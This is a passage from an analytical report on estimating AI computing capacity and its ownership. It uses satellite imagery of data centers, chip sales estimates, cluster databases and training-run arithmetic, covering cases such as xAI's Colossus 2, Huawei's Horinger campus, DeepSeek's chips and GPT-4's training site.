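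Even Epoch AI's corrected date of May for the next two buildings is in doubt, because Cleanview cites a Crusoe press release as evidence that they were not yet online in June. An image showing that a building is finished doesn't establish that it is online.

### Announced and visible capacity at Colossus 2

xAI's Colossus 2 data center has been the most public test of whether analysts can use images to check a company's claims. In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that it had reached 1 gigawatt. The Tom's Hardware article *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* compared that claim with a satellite image published by Epoch AI, which suggested that the site had only 350 megawatts of cooling.

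The table follows the buildup in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026).

| Date | What analysts could see | Estimated IT power |
|---|---|---|
| September 8, 2025 | 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW; gas turbines not fully connected | Not given |
| October 19, 2025 | Batteries in place, turbines apparently connected | 239 MW |
| January 13, 2026 | One array of large fans almost complete, two more begun | 239 MW |
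| April 6, 2026 | First array operating, second about half complete | 490 MW |
| June 15, 2026 | Cooling for about 850 MW, power supply for about 900 MW | 946 MW |

The January estimate of 239 megawatts is lower than the 350 megawatts of cooling, probably because the new array wasn't yet in use. By either figure, Musk's claim was far too high for the capacity then running. He may have been counting total facility power, which Epoch AI says is typically about 1.3 times IT power. By that measure, Colossus 2 would need roughly 770 megawatts of IT power to reach 1 gigawatt, and it passed that level between April and June. Epoch AI's late 2025 forecast that the site would get there in February was also too early, though by less than Musk's claim.

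Readers could easily assume that the IT power figures in the table come from the images, but they match numbers in SpaceX's S-1. SpaceX described a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 chips with 210 megawatts of "compute power", a second with 220 megawatts, and an expansion of more than 400 megawatts. Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean the power of the AI servers alone. Multiplying by its IT overhead of 1.14 reproduces all three levels in the table:

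210 × 1.14 ≈ 239 MW

(210 + 220) × 1.14 ≈ 490 MW

(210 + 220 + 400) × 1.14 ≈ 946 MW

The capacity of Colossus 2 is therefore a stated figure, but analysts' check of it against images is still useful. SpaceX's figure for the first cluster also agrees with SemiAnalysis's 2025 estimate of about 110,000 chips, which it based on a count of 119 chillers. Estimates made this way can't normally be expected to match so closely.

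The June figure is less certain. The cooling would support about 850 megawatts, 10% less than the published estimate. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended registration statement from the same month, gives the two Colossus sites a combined compute power of about 1.0 gigawatt. Colossus 1's servers use roughly 300 megawatts of that, based on the site's estimated IT power of 340 megawatts. This leaves about 700 megawatts for Colossus 2's servers, or 800 megawatts of IT power with overhead. SpaceX may have been rounding, or describing the site a few weeks earlier, but the true figure in mid-June could have been anywhere from about 800 megawatts to the published estimate of about 950.

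### Horinger, where documents are scarce

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, has a campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Analysts have no American-style permit files or securities filings to consult there, so they rely more on images. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. They excluded the northern zone because its roofs had few cooling towers, which suggested the buildings housed ordinary servers. In the other two zones, they found four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling and estimated their IT power at 286 megawatts.

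Analysts also looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what appeared to be water vapor above a cooling tower. Another showed colored "ghosts" around the fans, which appear when fans are turning because a satellite records different colors at slightly different moments. Three of the four buildings showed some sign of operation by August 2026. For the fourth, analysts used a local government notice that the building had completed an acceptance filing in September. They allowed three months for installing servers and estimated that it would open in late December.

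Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists only 170 megawatts of IT power in operation, although the buildings' combined capacity is 286 megawatts. The analysts multiplied each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported share of occupied racks in the Horinger New Area, which lowers the total to roughly 216 megawatts. They also left out the building that hasn't opened, which lowers it to 170. The occupancy rate covers a whole development zone, however, so Huawei's own buildings could be much fuller or emptier. A turning fan shows that a building contains something that needs cooling, but not how full its racks are.

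Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales to infer a total of about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. These are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, about 7% of their figure for Colossus 2, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the upper bound is only about an eighth of the Colossus 2 figure, so it is safe to conclude that Horinger is far smaller, although the exact percentage is uncertain.

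The images don't show whose models run at Horinger. Huawei's documents describe servers designed for training and running large models, and Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves a variety of users. Epoch AI lists Huawei as the chip owner but doesn't name a user. An analyst therefore can't tell whether any of the capacity is rented to a Chinese AI developer or whether a particular model was trained there.

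### Heat and activity

Thermal cameras record heat, so they offer better evidence of activity than ordinary photographs. Epoch AI uses thermal images from drones to help determine when data centers start operating, and images of xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven showed that the technique works well for power plants. However, someone has to fly the drone near the site on the right day. Thermal satellites could cover places that drones can't reach. The Federation expects HotSat-2, which has a resolution of 3.5 meters, to detect useful heat signals from data halls, chillers and substations, but it describes this as a subject for future research.

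Even a very good thermal image would probably not reveal whether the chips were training a model. Training and inference both turn electricity into heat, and a single image can't capture the swings in power that might distinguish them. A thermal image might help show how heavily a site is used, which counting fans can't do because it only measures capacity. According to Epoch AI, average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

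### Owners, users and workloads

Images can't show who owns the chips in a building. At best, an analyst can identify the company that built the site from a familiar design, as Epoch AI did with Amazon's buildings in Mississippi, and assume that the company also owns the chips. That assumption would be wrong at Abilene, where Crusoe built the halls and Oracle owns the chips.

Satellite images may show no sign that a data center has changed users. Anthropic took over Colossus 1 in May 2026, but the June 15 entry in Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer*, an online viewer of annotated images, records "no major changes" since February apart from some solar panels beside the building.

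Epoch AI lists Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI as users of Colossus 2, all on the basis of announcements and filings. Images of the roof would not show which chips were training Grok 5 and which Anthropic was renting.

Images are more useful for ruling out a site than for confirming one. A building without a roof or cooling can't have hosted a large training run, whatever its owner has announced, and a site with cooling for 350 megawatts can't have run a gigawatt of chips. Colossus 2 had chillers but no fully connected turbines in early September 2025, so any large model finished by then was almost certainly trained elsewhere. Ruling out a site this way requires an image from the period of the training run, and it becomes less useful as more large sites open and each developer has several places where it could have trained a model.

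## Chip sales estimates and cluster databases

Satellite images rarely reveal how many chips a building holds or who owns them, so some analysts estimate how many chips each designer has sold and divide the total among the buyers. Others compile lists of individual clusters and data centers from public reports. Sales estimates cover most of the world's AI chips and give a fairly good picture of which companies own the most, but they don't show where the chips are or what runs on them. The lists connect chips to places and sometimes to users, but they omit much of the world's capacity and are far more likely to miss some companies' chips than others'.

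### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon and other large designers have sold or delivered. Nvidia matters most, because its chips provide most of the world's AI compute, and it is also the easiest to study, because it reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. For each type of chip, the calculation is essentially:

Chips sold = computing revenue × share from that chip ÷ average price

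The revenue comes from Nvidia's accounts, the share mostly from its executives' remarks to investors, and the price from press reports and analysts. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia's computing revenue was $102.3 billion. Epoch AI attributes about 80% of 2023 and 2024 revenue to the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and uses an average 2024 price of about $28,200:

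$102.3 billion × 0.8 ÷ $28,200 ≈ 2.9 million chips

Epoch AI's full model, which works quarter by quarter and removes software and cloud revenue, gives about 2.7 million for 2024.

The price is the least reliable of the three inputs. Published figures for an H100 range from about $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some cover the chip alone and others include a share of the server's price. Nvidia also sells some complete servers, so part of its computing revenue comes from components other than the chips.

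Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare check on these estimates when he said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million of the newer Blackwell GPUs outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell. That is very good for an outside estimate, but the test was not fully independent because Epoch AI took Huang's statement into account when it set the Hopper prices in its model.

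Huang's figure for Blackwell was 6 million because he separately counted the two pieces of silicon, or dies, inside each GPU. An analyst who missed this would have doubled the GPU count. Epoch AI describes a similar source of confusion in the name GB200, which officially refers to a unit with two GPUs but which industry sources often use for a single GPU. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) says it counts Blackwell chips by die, but it counts 72 in a server rack that holds 72 GPUs and therefore 144 dies, so its figures are probably GPU counts.

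### Google's and Amazon's own chips

Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it buys, so Epoch AI starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which helps design the chips and arranges their manufacture. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips and networking in 2025. Roughly 65% of that, or $13 billion, came from custom chips, and Google probably paid about $12 billion of it. To estimate the price of a TPU, Epoch AI adds up the cost of its silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then allows for Broadcom's profit. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500.

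This method gives roughly 2 million TPUs a year in 2024 and 2025, but the result is sensitive to the assumed price per chip. Epoch AI's median estimate for the TPUv7 is $12,000, while one research firm put it at $8,000. At the lower price, the same spending would buy 50% more chips.

Epoch AI's largest known error was its January 2026 estimate that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips. The estimate relied partly on two large sites, New Carlisle and one in Mississippi, that together held about 1 million, and Epoch AI had to guess what share of all Trainium2 chips those sites represented. A month later Amazon said that 1.4 million had "landed". Epoch AI adopted that figure in March, having originally estimated about 1.8 times as many.

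If the site estimates were right, the two campuses held about three-quarters of all Trainium2 chips, a larger share than Epoch AI had assumed. Amazon would then have put most of the chips in capacity it was very likely renting to Anthropic. But the site estimates could have been too high.

Epoch AI gives most of its figures 90% confidence intervals that extend a factor of roughly 1.5 above and below the median. It is most confident in its Nvidia estimates and least confident in those for Trainium.

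### Dividing the chips among owners

Nvidia doesn't publish its sales to each customer, but it has said that its largest cloud and internet customers account for about half of its data center revenue. These customers, known as hyperscalers, are presumably Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle. To divide the revenue among them, Epoch AI starts with analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Microsoft provided 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025, Meta 9.3%, Amazon 7.5% and Google's parent company 5.6%. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 chips in 2024, more than twice as many as any other customer. Because hyperscalers pay an estimated 5% to 10% less per chip than other customers, Epoch AI increases their chip counts by 3% to 6%.

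Analysts' public estimates mostly stop in early 2025, so Epoch AI extended them and compared the results with companies' capital spending. If Meta had kept its 11% share of Nvidia's data center revenue, Nvidia's chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's spending during a huge AI expansion. Epoch AI found that implausible and raised Meta's share to about 13%. The adjustment is reasonable, but it is a judgment about what Meta probably bought, with no purchase record to support it.

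Press leaks are useful mainly for ruling things out. The Information reported that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks, which makes it unlikely that Google and Amazon had nearly stopped buying Nvidia's chips in favor of their own. The orders may overstate deliveries, though, because customers canceled or delayed some of them after the racks overheated.

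The Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200 chips for Stargate Abilene, but Epoch AI calculated that the chips should cost only about $20 billion. The $40 billion might have included a later expansion or other equipment. Oracle hadn't finished installing the 400,000 chips by April 2026, so an analyst who counted them all as existing capacity based on the report would have been wrong.

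CoreWeave's fleet is much easier to estimate because the company discloses more. It had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, then 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later, an increase of 1,472 watts per added GPU. In 2025 it reported only its power capacity, which reached 850 megawatts. Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China and estimated a fleet of about 497,000 GPUs. At typical rental prices, those chips would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's reported revenue of $5.1 billion.

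For xAI, Epoch AI reverses the usual method and estimates the company's chips from the capacity of its two Colossus sites. Epoch's site estimates also often rely on its ownership data, so agreement between the two databases is not independent confirmation.

### Who owns the world's AI chips

Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google owned the most. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's stock at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. TPUs provided almost 4 million of these (90% interval 3.1 million to 4.5 million). Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world total, excluding smuggled chips.

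A clerical error can shift these shares noticeably. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and again under "Other". The mistake added about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, to the world total, which would have made a hyperscaler share of 71% appear as about 68%.

The ranking of two companies can be more certain than their individual totals. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI estimates, Microsoft and Meta probably both own more than it estimates. The uncertainty intervals for their totals could therefore overlap even if there were little chance that Meta owned more Nvidia chips than Microsoft.

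Total sales also exceed the capacity in use, because manufacturers must first assemble chips into servers and operators must then install them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but that only about 16 million were operating if installation took one quarter, and fewer if it took longer.

The ownership estimates depend on assumptions that may not last. Through 2025, Epoch AI attributed every TPU to Google, which used some and rented out others. Anthropic then ordered $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom, and Epoch AI expects Anthropic to receive about 600,000 chips in 2026 if Broadcom delivers the planned gigawatt. That would be 10% to 20% of the year's production. A model trained on TPUs in 2025 almost certainly used chips that Google owned, but that inference is weaker for a model Anthropic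 trained in late 2026.

### From owners to users

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented capacity under the company that owns the chips. Measuring how much compute a developer uses requires a separate estimate, which Epoch AI began publishing in September 2026. The table gives end-of-2025 figures from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% interval | Main source |
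|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Own data centers |

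OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of their hardware, accounted for just under half of the total. But these figures don't separate training from other uses.

The estimate for OpenAI is the better supported of the two renters' figures. It starts from OpenAI's own statement of its power capacity, and a second calculation from its reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending in 2025 gives almost the same result, 1.64 million H100-equivalents. For Anthropic, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) relies mainly on a leaked investor memo in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a reason to make its lead look large and may not have had good information. By that figure, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, yet it reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Both could be right if Anthropic added much of its capacity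 late in the year or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's.

Nvidia told investors in its annual report for the year that ended in January 2026 that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words, so it is almost certainly the company. This is strong evidence that OpenAI rents Nvidia chips on a very large scale, but Nvidia didn't name the cloud companies or give each one's share of that revenue.

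### DeepSeek's 2,048 chips

The dispute over DeepSeek's chips shows how easily a company's total stock can be confused with the chips it used for one training run. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, said in its December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3 that it had trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export controls. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days if every chip ran continuously. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that came to $5.6 million. Much of the press presented this as the cost of developing the model, although DeepSeek had explicitly excluded earlier research and experiments.

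A simple calculation shows that the stated cluster was large enough. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training alone, so each H800 would have averaged about 340 trillion operations a second. That is roughly 35% of its peak at 16-bit precision, or 17% at the 8-bit precision DeepSeek used for much of the work. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) assumes 40% when estimating the cluster a large run needs. DeepSeek's figures are therefore plausible without hidden chips, though the calculation can't prove them true.

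In January 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips. About 10,000 were H800s and another 10,000 were H100s. Most of the rest were H20s, a much weaker chip for the Chinese market. SemiAnalysis believed that the two companies shared these chips, kept them in more than one place, and used them for trading and inference as well as research and training.

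The headline figure of 50,000 chips overstates DeepSeek's training capacity. An H20 has about a seventh of an H100's computing power, so 30,000 of them equal about 4,300 H100s. An H800 matches an H100's peak performance at the precisions used for training. On these estimates, the full stock would equal about 24,000 H100s, and the V3 cluster would be about 8% of it. It is normal for a developer to use such a small share of its chips for one run while the rest serve users or run experiments.

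Pilz and colleagues also recorded 30,000 H20s that DeepSeek "likely owns", but excluded them from their analysis because the chips might be at several sites. This record may not be independent support for SemiAnalysis, because the dataset's sources included SemiAnalysis articles.

In material accompanying its September 2025 *Nature* paper on the R1 model, DeepSeek confirmed that it also owned A100s, an older Nvidia chip. It said it had used them for preparatory experiments before training R1 on 512 H800s. This supports the general claim that DeepSeek owned more chips than those in the V3 cluster, but not the figure of 50,000.

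Allegations that DeepSeek uses banned chips have continued. In June 2025 an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around export controls. Nvidia replied that it had found in its own review that DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800s. That December, The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips, and Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this. In February 2026 another unnamed official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia.

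Officials may have seen intelligence that outsiders haven't, so these claims deserve some weight. But the public has no shipping documents or serial numbers to check them against. US officials also have an interest in showing that Chinese developers depend on American chips, and Nvidia has an interest in denying that its chips reach banned buyers. Most importantly, the claims about Blackwells concern later models, so even if true, they don't contradict what DeepSeek said about V3.

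Reports also conflict on which brand of chip DeepSeek uses. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, which examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on the company's platform, notes that DeepSeek is widely reported to train on Huawei's Ascend chips but hasn't disclosed this in its model cards or technical reports. DeepSeek could be using both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, for different models or different stages of training.

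The official who spoke in June 2025 also said DeepSeek had sought remote access to chips in Southeast Asian data centers. DeepSeek would be renting any capacity it obtained this way, so a sales estimate would credit the chips to the foreign company that owned them, and the data would not show DeepSeek's use.

Smuggling makes such estimates uncertain for China as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents in 2024 and 2025, while a median estimate of Nvidia's official sales there since 2022 is 400,000. Adding the smuggled chips would raise Chinese companies' share of the world total from just over 5% to between about 7% and 13%.

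### How Epoch AI built its cluster database

Epoch AI's first large list of hardware, originally called *AI Supercomputers* and later *GPU Clusters*, grew out of research by Pilz and colleagues. They wanted to include every cluster from 2019 onward that had AI chips and at least 1% of the performance of the largest cluster at the time. The chips had to be on one continuous campus, because public reports seldom describe networks in enough detail to show whether distant sites work together.

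The researchers ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", covering 12 days at a time from 2019 to early 2025. A language model read more than 20,000 web pages and extracted about 2,500 possible clusters. They also took entries from existing lists, including the Top500 ranking of supercomputers and Epoch AI's database of notable models. People then searched for each cluster's chips, owner, location and opening date, and an Epoch AI employee rechecked more than 500 important entries.

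The team used 470 of the resulting list's 825 entries in its analysis. It removed planned clusters, probable duplicates, poorly supported entries, systems that might not be on one campus, and systems that were too small or otherwise outside the definition. Some of the remaining entries required guesswork. For example, Amazon announced clusters of "more than 4,000" A100s without giving an exact number.

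For most entries, the listed opening date is the date someone first reported the cluster's existence, usually a few weeks to a few months after it opened. An analyst who used this date to rule out a cluster could wrongly exclude one that was already running when a model's training began.

Two fields in the database are directly relevant to whether capacity was rented. Epoch AI defines "Owner" as the owner of the hardware itself, and "Users" lists significant organizations known to use the cluster. In principle, an analyst could find every cluster where the owner and user differ.

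Both fields are filled in for 284 of the 482 records in the public version, or 59%. The fields for source links, supporting quotations and chip type are filled in for almost exactly the same number of records, while country and sector are nearly complete. Most of the incomplete records are therefore probably Chinese clusters from which Epoch AI removed identifying details, rather than clusters whose owners it couldn't identify.

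A filled "Users" field may reveal little. Epoch AI says the field will often just repeat the owner's name, and the entry "Cloud" means only that the owner offers the cluster for rent to the public, without naming anyone who rents it. An entry can also go out of date, as one for Colossus 1 would have when Anthropic took over the cluster.

To protect its sources, Epoch AI conceals the names of Chinese clusters, removes the links and rounds the figures to one significant digit. A cluster of 14,000 chips appears as 10,000, and one of 16,000 as 20,000. Pilz and colleagues report that some Chinese web pages disappeared or began to deliver malware after public reports cited them, and they withheld even their method of finding the clusters. Trusted researchers can ask for the full data. Others can use the public version to study China's total capacity, but not to connect DeepSeek or any other Chinese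 developer with a particular cluster.

### What the cluster database misses

The database covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's capacity in March 2025. Pilz and colleagues compared it with outside estimates of the chips that large companies owned and found that its coverage varied greatly by company. The table gives some results for the end of 2024. The outside estimates for Amazon and Google cover only H100s acquired that year.

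| Company | Outside estimate | Chips in the database | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 350,000 | 149,000 | 43% |
| CoreWeave | 175,000 | 57,000 | 33% |
| Microsoft | 475,000–855,000 | 118,000 | 14–25% |
| Google, Nvidia chips only | 170,000 | 8,000 | 5% |
| ByteDance | 310,000 | 8,000 | 3% |
| Amazon | 200,000 | None | 0% |
| Apple | 180,000 | None | 0% |

The paper gives CoreWeave's coverage as 22.8%, which would be correct for the company's full fleet of 250,000 GPUs but not for the 175,000 in the comparison. It also gives coverage for Amazon's cloud business as 0% in a table and 10% in a summary, and Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) repeats the 10%. The 10% probably comes from counting 20,000 H100s that Amazon had announced without saying whether they were on one campus. The researchers left these out of the analysis, but they would be exactly 10% of the 200,000.

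Coverage also depended on the chip designer. The database contained an estimated 20% to 37% of Nvidia's H100s and H200s and 18% of AMD's comparable chips, but under 4% of Google's TPUs. Nvidia and AMD sell to many customers and like to publicize successful projects. Google did not sell TPUs at that time, so it had little reason to announce more than a few large clusters. Hyperscalers generally had little to gain from describing their smaller clusters. Governments tended to be more open, so the database probably covered their systems better than companies' systems.

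The database is incomplete, and its totals give a badly wrong picture of who owns Nvidia's chips. It listed more chips for Meta than for Microsoft, Google and Amazon combined, whereas the outside estimates gave those three companies at least 845,000, more than twice Meta's total. Meta has no cloud business, while the other three are among the largest suppliers of rented capacity. Pilz and colleagues knew about this problem and declined to compare individual companies. They did compare countries, and the public and private sectors, because they thought those patterns were strong enough to hold despite the missing data.

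The researchers also found a plausible match in the database for about half of the 25 largest known training runs, even though the database covers a much smaller share of total capacity.

Epoch AI has since stopped recommending the cluster database and directs readers to its newer database of large data centers. The newer database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

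The improvement comes partly from better methods, including satellite images and capacity estimates based on cooling, and partly from the growth of very large sites, which lets a short list cover many chips. But the two coverage figures are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI judged the older database by several measures, including chip production and company holdings, and the newer one by its share of total deployed computing capacity.

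The newer database also has gaps, because Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites and generally includes only those that opened in 2024 or later. It may therefore miss the older data center where a developer trained a 2023 model, or a smaller site where the developer now does post-training. Many sites under 100 megawatts attract little attention, but together they could hold a significant share of the world's chips. Most entries are in the United States, although Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad to make coverage more even.

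### Why trackers rank sites differently

Trackers also disagree about the sites they all know about. *Data Centers 2026* (datacenterrichness, 2026) compared two rankings from around the start of the year. Epoch AI expected Amazon's New Carlisle campus to be the first to reach a gigawatt. SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth and put two groups of Google sites at the top, one around Omaha and one around Columbus, Ohio.

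Much of the disagreement comes from what each tracker counts as one site. SemiAnalysis ranks groups of campuses that are linked by fast networks and can share a training run, while Epoch AI lists each campus separately. Google's Omaha group, for example, includes Council Bluffs, across the state line in Iowa. Epoch AI's approach works better for identifying a building's chip owner, power supply or permits. SemiAnalysis's approach is better suited to a model like Gemini 2.5, which Google trained across several data centers, but it requires knowing which campuses Google has connected, which is harder to check from outside.

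The trackers also covered very different numbers of sites. SemiAnalysis sells access to data on about 5,000 facilities, whereas Epoch AI's public database had only 17 at the time. Epoch AI's ranking left out any site it hadn't yet studied, however large. But Epoch AI publishes its sources and reasoning for each site, so outsiders can find its mistakes more easily.

Rankings can also mix AI chips with other computing equipment. SemiAnalysis estimated that Google's Columbus sites had more than a gigawatt of capacity, with only about 500 megawatts of it for AI. The sites would rank above a 700-megawatt site full of AI chips by total capacity but below it by AI capacity.

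Air Street Press, an investment firm's publication, ranks companies instead of sites. It separates deployed Nvidia GPUs from those that companies are still installing or have only announced. It counts each GPU under its owner or operator and not again under the tenant, which avoids double counting. The GPUs at Abilene therefore count toward Oracle's total, and OpenAI could train a leading model on them and still appear to have almost no GPUs.

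## Matching a data center to a training run

Chip estimates and site databases can show that a developer had enough computing capacity in a certain place, but not that it trained a particular model there. Linking a model to a site usually takes a statement from someone involved, and for most of the largest known models, no one involved has named a site.

### A check of the 25 largest runs

Pilz and colleagues tested their cluster database by looking for the cluster behind each of the 25 largest training runs known on March 1, 2025. Their list of models was also one of their sources for clusters, so a run could match an entry that existed only because of that run. They counted those entries separately.

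| Evidence for a match | Runs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster reported independently of the run | GPT-4, Grok-3, Llama 3-70B, Llama 3.1-70B, Llama 3.1-405B, Mistral Large | 6 |
| Cluster known only from reports of the run | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Inflection-2, Reka Core | 3 |
| Plausible cluster, use unconfirmed | Grok-2, Nemotron-4 340B, Qwen2.5-72B | 3 |
| No match | Three Claude models, three other OpenAI models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mistral Large 2, Inflection-2.5 and four others | 13 |

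Of the six models in the first group, only Grok-3 has an unqualified match to a single cluster. The notes qualify the matches for GPT-4, Mistral Large and the two Llama 3.1 models with "likely" or "presumably", and they list two possible clusters for Llama 3-70B. The three Llama matches also rest on the same Meta engineering post, so they are closer to one finding than to three.

Pilz and colleagues write that they found official confirmation for only a third of the runs, which would be eight or nine. The first two groups add up to nine runs, or five without the "likely" and "presumably" matches, so those four apparently count as confirmed.

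The labels aren't entirely consistent either. Mistral Large is in the first group because it "likely used Leonardo", but the note cites no source for this. Grok-2 is only in the third group, although xAI's owner publicly named the supplier. This makes some sense because the check was about clusters, and a supplier's name doesn't identify one. But a run in the third group can therefore have better evidence behind it than a run in the first.

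The same check seems to have gone better for the 25 largest Chinese runs, with plausible clusters for 16. But eight of those matches are unconfirmed, and six of the eight are for versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Without the unconfirmed group, the Chinese list has eight matches and the worldwide list has nine.

### What arithmetic can rule out

An analyst who knows how much computation a run took can test whether a given cluster could have supplied it:

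Compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful calculation. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

Llama 3.1 405B is a good model to try this on because Meta disclosed nearly everything the formula needs. Its 2024 paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, reports 3.8 × 10^25 operations of pre-training on up to 16,000 H100s, with utilization between 38% and 43%. An H100's peak speed is about 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second in the 16-bit format Meta used. At 40% utilization:

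16,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 ≈ 6.3 × 10^18 operations per second

3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 6.3 × 10^18 ≈ 6.0 million seconds, or 70 days

Meta's model card gives 30.84 million chip-hours, which comes to 80 days on 16,000 chips. Interruptions probably explain most of the difference. Meta counted 419 unexpected ones in one 54-day period, although it says training ran more than 90% of the time.

The French cloud company Scaleway lists a cluster of 1,016 H100s that it built in 2023. The cluster would have needed about three years for the same run, so it can't have been the only site used to train a model that Meta released in July 2024. To rule out a site safely, an analyst should choose assumptions that favor it. Even with 50% utilization and half a year of uninterrupted training, a single site would have needed almost 5,000 H100s.

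Many sites were large enough for the run, including each of Meta's two clusters of 24,576 H100s and the block of 24,000 H100s that Oracle rented to xAI. Microsoft probably owned hundreds of thousands of H100s by the end of 2024, though nobody outside the company knows how it divided them among buildings. Analysts can't use the formula to choose among these candidates.

Meta's description of its network narrows the list. The paper says the 405B model trained over an Ethernet-based network and the smaller Llama 3 models over InfiniBand, a rival technology. Meta's engineering post on the two clusters says one used Ethernet and the other InfiniBand. An analyst can therefore tell which cluster trained the 405B model, which is more than Pilz and colleagues' note claims. But neither the paper nor the post gives the cluster's address.

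Each input can also be wrong. An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, so an analyst who took the 8-bit speed from a database of H100-equivalents would calculate 35 days for Meta's run instead of 70. Outsiders often have to infer the type of chip. Epoch AI, for example, assumes Nvidia B200s for a Microsoft site that was operating by the second quarter of 2025. Peak speed doesn't show whether the chips have a network fast enough for a large run. Pilz and colleagues estimate that upgrading a weak network costs roughly 10% to 20% of a cluster's total cost, so a weak network in an old report isn't a safe reason to rule out a site.

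Most leading developers no longer publish how much computation they use for training, so analysts estimate it. They sometimes do this by calculating it from the number of chips in the cluster they think the developer used and the likely training time. Such an estimate can't help confirm that the developer used that cluster, because it already assumes so.

### GPT-4 in Iowa

The case that GPT-4 was trained in Iowa begins with statements from Microsoft. According to *A.I. tools fueled a 34% spike in Microsoft's water consumption*, an Associated Press story (O'Brien and Fingerhut, 2023), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, disclosed in May 2023 that the company had built a supercomputing data center in Iowa exclusively so that OpenAI could train GPT-4. A Microsoft executive also said in a speech that the model "was literally made next to cornfields west of Des Moines".

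Smith's statement is good evidence because it concerns one past run and comes from Microsoft, which owned the data center. Microsoft gained from the association with GPT-4, but it would have gained as much by naming any other state.

O'Brien and Fingerhut are more cautious than Smith, writing that the two companies went to West Des Moines to do "at least some of that work". Their caution is reasonable, since OpenAI spent months refining GPT-4 after finishing the main training in August 2022, and Smith didn't say in his remarks where it did the refining.

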